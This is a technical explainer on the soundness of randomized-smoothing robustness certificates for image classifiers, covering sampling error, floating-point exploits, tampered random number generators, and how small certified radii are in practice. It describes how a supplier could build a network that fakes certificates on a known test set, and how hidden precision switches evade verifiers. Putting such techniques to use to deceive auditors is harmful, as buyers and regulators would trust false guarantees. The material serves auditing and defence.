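A program can also go wrong by choosing the label and computing the bound from the same votes. Suppose f returns two labels with probability exactly 1/2 each on an image, so that no positive radius is justified. CERTIFY picks one of them using its first 100 votes, and the fresh sample then has up to a 0.001 chance of favouring that label strongly enough for a certificate. If the program instead picks the winner of the main sample, a large enough majority for either label will produce a certificate, and the chance of this can reach 0.002. With the two-class formula, the chance can at most double,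 because at most two labels can each have about half of the vote. A program that uses the longer formula must also account for errors in its estimate of the runner-up, including picking the wrong one.

### Valid ways to stop early

Voráček offers a valid way to stop early, using a confidence sequence. This rule gives an interval after every vote and guarantees that, except with probability alpha, all of the intervals contain the true probability at the same time. The program can therefore check the interval after any vote and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

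One of the constructions divides alpha among a series of scheduled looks. The program recalculates its bound only when the number of votes reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. At 2^k votes it allots α/(k(k + 1)), and these amounts add up to exactly alpha over an infinite series of looks. Because the gap between looks keeps doubling, the first 131,072 votes include only 17 looks, and the seventeenth still gets 1/306 of alpha. If the program looked after every vote, it would have to divide alpha into far smaller pieces, and the confidence intervals would be wider.

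Being able to stop early reduces the certified radius somewhat. At 131,072 unanimous votes, a bound planned for that sample size gives a radius of 3.88 sigma, while the scheduled look gives about 3.73 sigma. But many images need far fewer votes when testing only whether a given radius holds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compared one of Voráček's confidence sequences with the standard procedure on CIFAR-10. The confidence sequence took 1.2 seconds per image and the standard procedure took 9.8. For networks trained with noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 40.9% with the confidence sequence and 41.4% with the standard procedure.

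Voráček also removes the excess caution in the Clopper–Pearson bound by adding a random number. A count of n votes has only n + 1 possible results, so the standard bound can meet alpha exactly for only a few values of p_A and is stricter than necessary for the rest. The randomized version draws a number W between 0 and 1 and finds the p at which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) = α.

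When W is 1, this is the ordinary bound, and any smaller W gives a higher one. With this bound, the failure probability is exactly alpha for every p_A between 0 and 1, and Voráček proves that no other valid interval is tighter.

The gain is greatest for unanimous votes, and this case also shows how little one can infer from alpha about a single certificate. With 100,000 identical votes, a W of 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81 to 3.84 sigma, and a W of 0.01 raises it to 4.07. If W falls below 0.001, no p below 1 solves the equation, so the lower bound becomes 1 and the radius infinite. That certificate is obviously false unless g gives the same label to every possible image. The procedure's guarantee still holds, because this happens in at most one run in 1,000. A supplier who uses randomized intervals should draw W once per image and record it. Redrawing W until the radius looks good voids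 the guarantee, and is the easiest way to do so because it requires no network runs.

### Numbers that look like alpha

Alpha is meaningful only if the votes came from running f on noisy copies of the input. Some faster methods put other numbers into the same formula and print a radius in the same format.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict how the votes for an image would be divided. It multiplies the predicted shares by 100,000 and enters them into the Clopper–Pearson bound as if they were real counts. It runs f on only 100 noisy copies, to check that the predicted winner matches the real one. Certification takes about 0.02 seconds instead of 11.5. But the bound corrects for random sampling error, and the predicted counts don't come from a sample, so an alpha of 0.001 here doesn't limit how wrong the second network may be.

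The predicted radius is often far off. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted radii with those from real sampling on CIFAR-10, using only images where both were above 0.25. Depending on sigma and the size of the predicting network, the predicted radius was too long on 18.7% to 22.9% of all test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A slight excess could be harmless because the sampled radius is a conservative estimate, but at these radii it is conservative by only about 0.01, while the average excess at sigma 0.5 was between 0.157 and 0.205. Some of the longer radii may still be correct, since g can be stable beyond what the vote shares prove, but they are not guaranteed.

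The certified accuracy curve hides errors in individual radii. At sigma 0.5 and radius 0.5, the smallest predicting network gives a certified accuracy of 43.1%, and real sampling gives 42.7%. These figures are close because the radii that are too long roughly cancel those that are too short. A close match between two curves is therefore poor evidence that any individual certificate is correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates still need a stronger mathematical foundation.

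The Laplace-bridged method has the same weakness, but it is less obvious because the method does draw random samples. It draws them from its fitted distribution instead of from f's votes, so more draws bring the bound closer to the fitted probability, even if that probability is far from f's real vote share. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes a theorem about the error of the fit, but the theorem contains a constant that the method never evaluates, so it gives no amount to subtract from p_A. The stated failure probability therefore covers none of the gap reported earlier between the shortcut's certificates and real votes.

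A certificate's guarantee can also be sound but weaker than usual. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the long vote on each new image with a single run of the network on one noisy copy. The system approves the image if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they first run full certification on a few hundred unlabelled images. The method guarantees that, on average over future images, no more than a chosen share (5% by default) will be approved even though an attacker has changed their label.

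They also call this share alpha, but they average over images as well as noise, whereas CERTIFY's alpha of 0.001 applies to each image separately. The quick test could therefore fail on one kind of image far more than 5% of the time if it fails less often on others, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or subgroup. The guarantee also requires that the clean images resemble those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which images to start from.

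In the paper's ImageNet test at radius 0.14, the quick test approved 56% of images, while full certification approved 70%. False approvals made up 2.29% of all images, or about 4% of those the quick test approved. The decision to approve took one network run instead of 1,950, although finding the label still took 50. The paper suggests using the method to audit large datasets or to decide which inputs need the full procedure. It suits those purposes well, but it cannot replace the certificate for the cat photograph.

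### Do critical uses rule smoothing out?

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue that even a false-positive rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical applications, because guarantees there must be absolute. They add that a smaller alpha would require significantly more noisy copies. They instead build a network whose output scores cannot change faster than its input does. One run of this network gives a radius with no failure probability, and the certificate covers the network itself instead of a vote over noisy copies.

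The claim that a smaller alpha requires much more computation is mostly wrong. The number of copies needed to keep the same maximum radius grows with the logarithm of 1/alpha, so each thousandfold reduction in alpha adds only 100,000 copies to the standard sample.

| Alpha | Largest radius with 100,000 copies, in sigmas | Copies needed to keep 3.81 sigmas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.81 | 100,000 |
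| 1 in 10 million | 3.60 | 233,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.53 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.45 | 400,000 |

With the same number of copies, the cat photograph would still have a radius of about 1.12 at an alpha of one in a trillion. Cohen and colleagues also varied alpha in their ImageNet experiments and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. The radius shrinks more for suppliers who use few copies. With 1,950 copies, lowering alpha from one in 1,000 to one in a billion reduces the maximum radius from 2.69 to 2.31 sigma.

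The objection is stronger when alpha is set to the usual 0.001, particularly in a system that certifies every incoming image and trusts those that pass. An attacker who can submit 1,000 images that fall just short of the required radius has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. With alpha at one in a billion, even a million such images would give at most a 0.1% chance. A supplier with a critical application should therefore set alpha according to how many images an attacker could submit.

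Hu and colleagues' objection to smoothing's computing time is stronger, since their method needs one run where smoothing needs thousands. But their largest ImageNet model, with two billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of only 22.4% at radius 1, while the smoothed classifier from 2019 reached 37% with alpha at 0.001. Smoothing cannot satisfy a rule that requires a guarantee with no failure probability. If the rule allows a stated risk, sampling error can be made smaller than almost any other risk in the system, including the risk of coding errors, which alpha does not cover.

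## Check the arithmetic and the random numbers

The theorem and alpha depend on CERTIFY adding exact Gaussian noise to exact pixel values. A real program rounds the numbers it stores and gets its noise from a formula that only imitates randomness. Rounding seems to make almost no difference for ordinary networks, but a supplier who exploits it can obtain badly wrong certificates, and so can someone who tampers with the noise.

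### How rounding leaves a trace in the noise

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a small number can have more decimal places than a large one. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

Because computers round numbers, the last digits of a noisy value can rule out some of the pixel values it might have come from. For example, if a toy computer keeps three significant decimal digits, adding noise of 0.0123 to a pixel value of 0.824 gives 0.8363, which it rounds to 0.836. On this computer, a noisy value of 0.0123 cannot have come from that pixel. The noise would have had to be about −0.81, and the computer stores numbers of that size to only three decimal places. Noise of −0.812 gives 0.012, noise of −0.811 gives 0.013, and the computer can't represent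 any noise in between. A pixel value of 0 could produce 0.0123, with noise of 0.0123.

These traces accumulate across a whole image. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) found that, at sigma 1, every pixel value of 5/255 or more has another value within 2/255 of it that could not have produced some of its noisy versions. These make up at least 1% of the first value's noisy versions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If half of them are at least 5/255 and each is changed to such a nearby value, the chance that a noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the changed image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million.

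The two images are about 0.3 apart. In exact arithmetic, their noise distributions would overlap by 88%, and the theorem relies on this overlap to relate the vote at one image to the vote at the other. In floating point, if we draw 100,000 noisy copies of the first image, there is only about a 2% chance that adding noise to the second image could have produced any of them. An f that depends on the last digits can therefore treat the two sets of copies completely differently.

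### A false certificate from one line of code

Voráček and Hein built such an f for inputs that consist of a single number:

f(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x, and 0 otherwise, with a = 210/255.

The condition is always true in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it tests, approximately, whether x could be a noisy version of a. On the toy computer, with a = 0.824, the value 0.836 passes because subtracting 0.824 leaves 0.012, and adding 0.824 back restores 0.836. The value 0.0123 fails because subtracting 0.824 gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812, and adding 0.824 back then gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123.

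They smoothed this f at sigma 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies and alpha at 0.001. Every noisy copy of the input 210/255 got label 1. They used a simpler, looser bound than Clopper–Pearson and obtained a certified radius of 1.26, where Clopper–Pearson would have given 1.9. The input 0 is 0.82 away, within that radius, but only 46% of its copies got label 1, so its smoothed label is 0. Sampling error cannot explain this, because 46% of 100,000 votes is about 25 standard errors below half.

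### From one number to a whole test set

The same test works on images. The function f can store an image, compare each value of a noisy copy with the stored one, and return 1 only if every value passes the test. At sigma 1, the stored image gets a radius of 3.81, the largest that CERTIFY can return with 100,000 copies. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values of each CIFAR-10 test image by 1/255, a change of length less than 0.09, and the share of votes for label 1 fell to 20% or less for every image.

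For their main construction they sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, 0 and 1, and stored the first 500 test images of each group in f. Given a noisy copy, f does the following:

1. If the copy could have come from a stored image in group 1, it returns 1.
2. Otherwise, if the copy could have come from a stored image in group 0, it returns 0.
3. Otherwise, it looks only at the first pixel value and returns 1 if that is above 127/255, and 0 if not.

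On the stored images, almost every noisy copy gets the right label in step 1 or 2, and smoothing at sigma 1 certifies all 1,000 images to radius 3. To change a label, an attacker lowers every value except the first by 1/255, so that noisy copies no longer match a stored image, and moves the first value by 240/255. This puts the first value on the wrong side of 127/255 wherever it started, and at least about two thirds of the noisy copies then get the wrong label. The whole change has a length of 0.97, so each of the 1,000 images has an adversarial example within distance 1, although its certificate rules out any within distance 3.

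A buyer might not notice anything odd about the network, because the matching needs only standard linear layers and ReLU units. Voráček and Hein sketch how a company could use this to cheat a test agency whose test images it knows. The company would combine the construction with an ordinary network. The product would use the construction's label when its vote is lopsided, as it is on the stored images, and the ordinary network when the vote is split, with each label getting at least 10%. It would then work normally for customers and have excellent certificates on the test set. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and reduced their emissions for it.

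This cheat fails on images the company has never seen, so an agency should keep some of its test images secret. The cheat also requires every calculation to use the same precision. If the program scales the images in single precision and then switches to double, the last digits are already lost, so the matching will probably fail.

### The repair

Voráček and Hein also provide a certification procedure that remains valid despite rounding errors. It works for inputs that lie on a grid, such as the pixel values of a digital image.

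1. Put a rounding step in front of f. It moves each noisy value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 and limits extreme values (in one CIFAR-10 test, to between −6 and 7). The certificate covers f and this step together.
2. Calculate the probability that the noise, once rounded, shifts a value by j steps of 1/255. This is the area under the normal curve from (j − ½)/255 to (j + ½)/255. Software that can calculate to any number of digits does this once for each sigma, which took four to six minutes.
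3. Divide the integers from 0 to 2^64 − 1 into consecutive ranges, one for each j, with sizes proportional to these probabilities.
4. For each pixel value, draw a random integer, see which range it falls in, and shift the pixel by that number of steps. This only adds whole numbers, so nothing needs rounding.
5. If a draw lands exactly on the border between two ranges, count that copy as a vote against the candidate label.
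6. Run f on the copies and calculate the lower bound and the radius as usual.

The rounding step counts as part of f, so the theorem still applies. The procedure assumes only a source of fair random bits. It certifies a radius of 0.6 for the one-line classifier, which is correct because the label doesn't change until a distance of 0.82.

Two simpler remedies fall short. One is to check that f gives the same label for every possible rounding of a noisy copy, but the available bounds on how fast a deep network's output can change are far too loose for that. The other is to add the noise and then round the result to about two decimal places. In single precision, this leaves about 14% of ImageNet copies with at least one value too close to a rounding border for the result to be certain. Counting those copies as votes against the label would limit the radius to about 1.08 sigma. The problem remains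 in half precision, and neither remedy corrects rounding errors inside the program that generates the Gaussian noise.

The next table gives the certification time per image on a Tesla V100, a graphics processor.

| Network | Noisy copies | Standard procedure | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
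| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

The repair is nearly free only if all images share the same noise, which allows false certificates to cluster.

Inputs that are not on a grid, such as sensor readings, need one more step. The supplier can round the input to a grid, certify the rounded input, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the radius. For 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, the deduction is at most 0.028. The 2022 paper gives 0.055, which is twice the correct figure.

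### Ordinary networks

Voráček and Hein ran the standard and the repaired procedure on networks that Salman and colleagues had trained. On CIFAR-10, the two procedures' certified accuracies never differed by more than one percentage point, or five of the 500 test images, at any listed radius. In their first comparison, both certified accuracies were 50.2% at sigma 0.5 and radius 0.5. The ImageNet results were similarly close.

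These networks show no sign of reacting to the last digits of the noise, so a buyer who trusts the supplier has little reason to discard an older certificate for a similar network. Still, a certificate from the standard procedure is unproven once rounding is taken into account, and as Voráček and Hein say, failing to find a counterexample is not a proof. Since the repair adds so little overhead for images, there is no good reason to leave it out of a new certificate.

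Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a similar divide between ordinary and malicious networks for certificates that rely on a limit to how fast a network's scores can change, rather than on noise. Murray tested a certifier that has a machine-checked proof and calculates in exact fractions, while the networks ran in single precision. For ordinary networks, the false certificates Murray found had radii of about two millionths or less. Murray then added a huge constant inside a network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, and subtracted its effect in the last layer. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but a search found adversarial examples within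 that distance for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network altered the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Murray's new certifier adds a limit on rounding error and rejects all of these.

A certifier can also make rounding errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with tiny weights for which a published certifier calculates a maximum rate of change of 0, so it would approve any radius. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), flaws in that certifier let it certify one model at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although adversarial examples exist within that distance.

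### Attacks on the last digits of the radius

A program can also round the radius itself upward. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples in the small gap between the true radius and the reported one. Their attack moves the input toward the nearest boundary by the reported radius, then tries many neighbouring points that differ only in their last digits.

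They used two threat models, which differ in how they measure the length of the change. In the weak model, the program calculates the length with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the result may be slightly too low. In the strong model, it calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the length, so a successful attack does violate the certificate.

| Classifier attacked | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
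|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ordinary three-layer network | 15.83% | not tested |
| Three-layer network restricted to positive hidden-layer weights | 60.76% | not tested |

The success rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because rounding pushes the radius up about half the time. Most of the violations are far too small to matter. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change measured 333.6087764918924. But subtracting a small fixed margin does not always work, because the error can be large. In a contrived linear model with inputs in the billions, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks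 an upper and a lower limit through every step. It reduced their success rate against random linear classifiers to zero. In smoothing, rounding error of this kind affects only the calculation that turns a vote count into a radius. In double precision, rounding the radius down to three decimals is more than enough to offset it.

They also reported successful attacks on a smoothed network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The highest success rate was 21.11%, at sigma 7 with 100 noisy copies. It fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies. At sigma 1, the attack succeeded on only one image out of 2,115.

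Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They suggested that the attack succeeded because it relied on plain majority votes, which can go wrong by chance, and because it tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a success if any got a different label. If the right label has a true share of 60%, a vote over 100 copies goes wrong about 1.7% of the time, so at least one failure in 1,000 tries is practically certain. The attack also succeeded less often when the vote used more copies, which fits this explanation because extra copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study how their success rate relates to smoothing's own failure probability. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that rounding breaks smoothing, though Voráček and Hein proved that it can with the classifiers they built.

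### Lower precision and different hardware

Suppliers often run a network in lower precision to save time and memory. Half precision rounds about 8,000 times as coarsely as single precision, so adding noise in that format makes the problem worse. With the repaired procedure, the program can convert a noisy copy to half precision after drawing it, because the conversion is then part of f.

Quantization goes further and stores the network's weights as small integers, often of 8 bits. This creates a new f, but the supplier may not have to start again. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, run the old and new networks on the same noisy copies and calculate an upper limit, ζ, on how often they disagree. The new radius is

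R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ),

where p_A is the old lower bound. For an ImageNet network converted to 8 bits, ζ averaged 0.006. In the cat example, this would lower the bound from 0.989 to 0.983 and the radius from 1.145 to 1.06. The failure probability becomes the sum of the alphas for the two estimates. The deduction costs more when the vote is nearly unanimous. A radius of 1.91 would fall to about 1.25, so for such images Ugare and colleagues certify the new network from scratch.

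A quantized network can be as certifiably robust as the original. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measures certified radii while searching for the number of bits to use in each layer, and in many cases it matches the original network's certified robustness. However, using integers doesn't by itself make a certificate sound. Voráček and Hein found an incorrect step in the proof for a 2021 method by Lin and colleagues that smooths with integer arithmetic only.

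The same weights can behave differently on another machine. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but in double precision it is 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this sum as a hidden switch in an MNIST network. The network was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% in the other, and all ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the switch. Another of their switches depends on the order in which the machine adds numbers. On the same graphics processor with the same software, the network with this switch was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

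They tested deterministic verifiers, but the second switch is a particular concern for smoothing. CERTIFY usually runs noisy copies in large batches, while a production system may use small ones. The theorem applies only to the program that produced the votes, so a certificate computed with large batches gives no guarantee for small ones if the network behaves differently in them.

### Tampered random numbers

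Certification also relies on the software that generates the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) considers an attacker who controls only the random number generator. The attacker might have altered a software library or the cloud platform on which certification runs. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the company RSA used by default.

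They altered the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The generator produces 64 random bits at a time, which NumPy turns into one Gaussian number. Eight bits choose a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 fix the position within the slice. Each attack changes one of these groups. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at sigma 0.25, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. For images that got the same label with tampered and untampered noise, they compared the two certified radii.

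| Change to the noise | Images with a radius more than 1.5 times as long | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| All values positive | 28% | 81 times |
| Some negative values made positive (subtlest version) | 9% | 18 times |
| Values moved towards zero (strongest version) | 26% | 41 times |
| Values moved towards zero (subtlest version) | 7% | 6 times |
| Fewer values near zero (strongest version) | 4% | 2.1 times |

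The 81-fold increase is less serious than it sounds, because no radius can exceed 0.80 with these settings, so that image's original radius must have been below 0.01. The damage in more typical cases is still serious, because Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the true radius for 17% of images. Dahiya and colleagues relied on that figure instead of attacking the images inside the inflated radii.

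Standard randomness tests can miss this tampering if the sample is small. For three of its 15 tests for random bits (frequency, cumulative sums and runs), NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits. At that length, the three tests missed the subtlest versions, and they began to detect them only above 100,000 bits. With a million bits, they caught every attack. A certification run produces far more data than that, since a million bits is only enough for about five noisy CIFAR-10 images. Testing the finished Gaussian values is a useful second check. A standard normality test on 5,000 values caught all but one of the sign and towards-zero attacks at the usual threshold of 0.01. However, none of the normality tests tried caught every attack reliably, and a careful attacker could design changes to pass a known set of tests.

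*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed the main machine-learning frameworks and found that almost none test whether their Gaussian random numbers follow a Gaussian distribution. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX have no built-in cryptographically secure generator, meaning one whose output no efficient program can tell apart from true randomness. The only secure add-on for PyTorch has not been updated since 2021 and needs modification to work with newer versions. Keras starts from a fixed seed by default.

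A secure generator matters for certification because a malicious f could in principle recognise the output of a weaker one. Since f is an efficient program, it cannot recognise a secure generator's output. Prabhu and colleagues offer a tool, RNGGuard, that finds calls to random functions in a library and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. The replacement slows the program moderately, and continuous statistical testing slows it much more.

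### Audit list

- **Rerun a sample of certificates.** Use your own machine, your own generator and some images the supplier has never seen. Large differences from the supplier's radii need an explanation.
- **Ask how the program adds noise.** For images, it should draw whole steps on the pixel grid. The production system must include the same rounding step.
- **Match the production set-up.** Compare precision, hardware, software versions and batch size with those used for certification. After quantization, ask for new certificates or a measured ζ.
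- **Check that f has no memory.** The theorem fails for a program that counts its calls and changes its answers after the first million. Restart it between tests and vary the order of the images.
- **Identify the generator and its seed.** Test at least a million of its bits, and test the Gaussian values separately.

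## Compare the certified radius with changes that occur in practice

The certificate for the cat photograph covers every change with an L2 length below 1.145. Cohen and colleagues note that in an 8-bit image, where values run from 0 to 255, a change of length 1.0 can move one pixel value by all 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A colour pixel has three values, so turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which the certificate does not cover.

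Tiny changes also add up when they affect the whole picture. Suppose someone brightens the photograph by a single level, so that each of its 150,528 values rises by 1/255. The length of this change is

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52.

Nobody would see the brightening, but its length is greater than 1.145. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same brightening has a length of 0.22.

For any change to an ImageNet-sized image, the L2 length is 1.52 times the root-mean-square size in levels (the square root of the average squared change per value). The cat certificate therefore covers changes with a root-mean-square size of up to 0.75 levels.

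### Shifts, rotations and compression

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually produces a very long change. If the left half of an image is black and the right half is white, the shift alters one column of 224 pixels. Each of the column's 672 values changes by the full range, so the length of the change is √672, or about 25.9. If the two halves differ by only a tenth of the range, the length is still 2.6, more than twice the cat's radius. A detailed photograph has many such edges.

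A rotation is a shift that grows with distance from the centre. Turning a 224 by 224 image by one degree moves the middle of each side by about 2 pixels and the corners by about 2.8, so any edges there move further than in the one-pixel shift.

The length of a JPEG compression error can be calculated from the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image quality in decibels. At this image size, the length is 388 × 10^(−decibels/20). At 40 decibels, usually considered good quality, the length is 3.9. The compression error fits inside the certified ball around the cat image only above about 51 decibels.

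g will probably still return "cat" for a slightly brighter or recompressed photograph, because these changes do not aim at a weak point of the classifier, but the certificate provides no proof of it.

A buyer can measure the changes that matter for their use with a few lines of code. They can take a hundred of their own images, re-save them, shift them by a pixel or photograph the same scene twice, and calculate the length of each difference on the 0 to 1 scale. If nearly all the lengths exceed the certified radii, the certificates protect against very little other than deliberate changes spread thinly across the image.

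### The same radius on a larger image

A radius of 0.5 allows every value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 2.3 levels, but every value in an ImageNet-sized image to change by only a third of a level. Radii from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even though papers report them in the same units.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. If we shrink a noisy 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the noise level falls by a factor of 4, so sigma 0.5 on the large image does about as much damage as 0.125 on the small one. A developer can therefore use four times as much noise on the large image and get four times the radius for the same vote. But the same uniform brightness change also has four times the L2 norm on the large image, so the larger radius gives no extra protection against it.

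### Attackers who measure changes differently

Many attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel value, called the L∞ norm of the change, instead of the L2 length. If no value changes by more than t, the L2 length is at most t√d, where d is the number of values, and it equals t√d when every value changes by exactly t. An L2 radius of r therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only r/√d. For ImageNet-sized images, √d is about 388.

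Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, state the conversion for any pair of norms. For a certificate with radius r in the norm p, attacks of size s in the norm q remain possible once

s > min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) × r.

With p = 2 and q = ∞, the factor is 1/√d, as in the case just described. With q = 1, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute values of the individual changes, the factor is 1, so the radius stays the same.

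The next table applies the conversion to several radii. Its last column shows how many colour values an attacker could set to anything without leaving the ball.

| L2 radius | Change allowed to every value, 224 by 224 image | Change allowed to every value, CIFAR-10 image | Values that may change without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 levels | 2.3 levels | 0 |
| 1.145 | 0.75 levels | 5.3 levels | 1 |
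| 2.0 | 1.3 levels | 9.2 levels | 3 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 levels | 13.8 levels | 8 |

A better analysis of the same votes cannot improve the second and third columns, because vote shares alone cannot prove stability against any change longer than R. Covering an attacker who may change every value in an ImageNet-sized image by four levels would require an L2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires a sigma of at least 1.6, and the accuracy of the 2019 classifiers had already fallen to 44% at sigma 1.0.

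Papers sometimes compare results under the two norms at the same numerical values, even though those values don't represent the same size of change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 0.05 and 0.15 with certified accuracy at L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15. If an attacker can alter ten features, an L∞ change of 0.15 can have an L2 length of 0.47, about three times the certified radius it is compared with. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof that the certificate covers the attacks, but a reader who sees only the two columns could easily conclude that it does.

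### Radii reached on ImageNet

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen a great deal since 2019. The table shows the percentage at five radii, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019, best sigma for each radius | 49 | 37 | – | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser at sigma 0.5, as reported by Sun and colleagues | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 | – |
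| Diffusion denoiser at sigma 1.0, as reported by Sun and colleagues | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | – |
| Noise level chosen for each image, Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |
| Classifier trained on the denoiser's worst errors, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Deterministic certificate, Hu and colleagues, 2026 | – | 22.4 | – | – | – |

The highest figures come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They observed that a diffusion model estimates the noise in an image before removing it, and that its errors grow with sigma. These errors make the cleaned-up image differ from the photographs the classifier learned from. To correct for this, they searched for noise patterns whose removal leaves the most misleading errors, and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

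The test used only 100 ImageNet photographs, so the figures are rough. A result of 64 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 73%. The paper's classifier certified five more images at radius 1.0 than one trained on random denoising errors, but only one more at radius 2.0. The gain of seven images at both radius 1.5 and radius 3.0 is more convincing.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and radius that comes with a single sigma. Their system has two smoothed networks. The first selects a noise level for the image, and the second classifies the image with that much noise. The theorem still holds if the selected noise level is the same throughout the ball, so the system certifies that selection too. It reports the smaller of two radii, one for the noise level and one for the label, and computes each with an allowed failure probability of half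 of alpha.

The 2025 abstract reports ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains over an earlier method that also varies the noise, so the 17.1% is a rise from 41.0% to 48.0%. The new system does slightly worse than a plain denoiser with a fixed sigma of 0.5 at all three radii. It does better at radius 2.0, where the plain denoiser scores zero because 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 1.60 at that sigma, but a fixed sigma of 1.0 does better still. The system is therefore useful to someone who needs a single classifier for both small and large radii, but a supplier with one target radius is better off choosing one sigma for it.

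Deterministic certificates still achieve lower certified accuracy at these distances. Hu and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, for a separately trained network that labels 57.0% of unaltered images correctly. If every value in the image changes equally, that radius allows each to change by less than a tenth of a level.

The gains since 2019 are mostly in the share of images that get a certificate at a given radius. The radii are still between 0 and 3, and even a radius of 3.0 does not cover a uniform brightness change of two levels, which measures 3.04.

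### When the ball is too large

A ball can also be large enough to contain images whose correct label is different. A certificate for such a ball guarantees that the classifier gives every image in it the same label, and therefore that it mislabels some of them.

In a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image, some handwritten 4s have an open top, and filling a gap four pixels wide and two pixels thick can turn the 4 into a 9. Changing those eight pixels from black (0) to white (1) is a change of length √8, or 2.83. The best MNIST classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues at sigma 1.0 has an average certified radius of 2.886, counting wrongly labelled images as zero. A ball of that radius around such a 4 would include the 9, and the certificate would guarantee that the classifier still labels it "4".

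Photographs are less exposed to this problem because two unrelated photographs are usually very far apart. If their values differ by a quarter of the range on average (in the root-mean-square sense), the distance between them is 97. But the true label can depend on a small detail. Suppose a classifier decides whether a car must stop, and a distant traffic light takes up two by two pixels. Changing pure red to pure green alters two of the three values in each pixel by the full range, which again gives a distance of 2.83. A certificate with a radius of 3.0 would cover this change but not a brightness change of two levels, which no driver could see. The L2 norm adds up squared changes regardless of what they depict, so the same radius can be too large to exclude a change in the true label and too small to include an invisible change.

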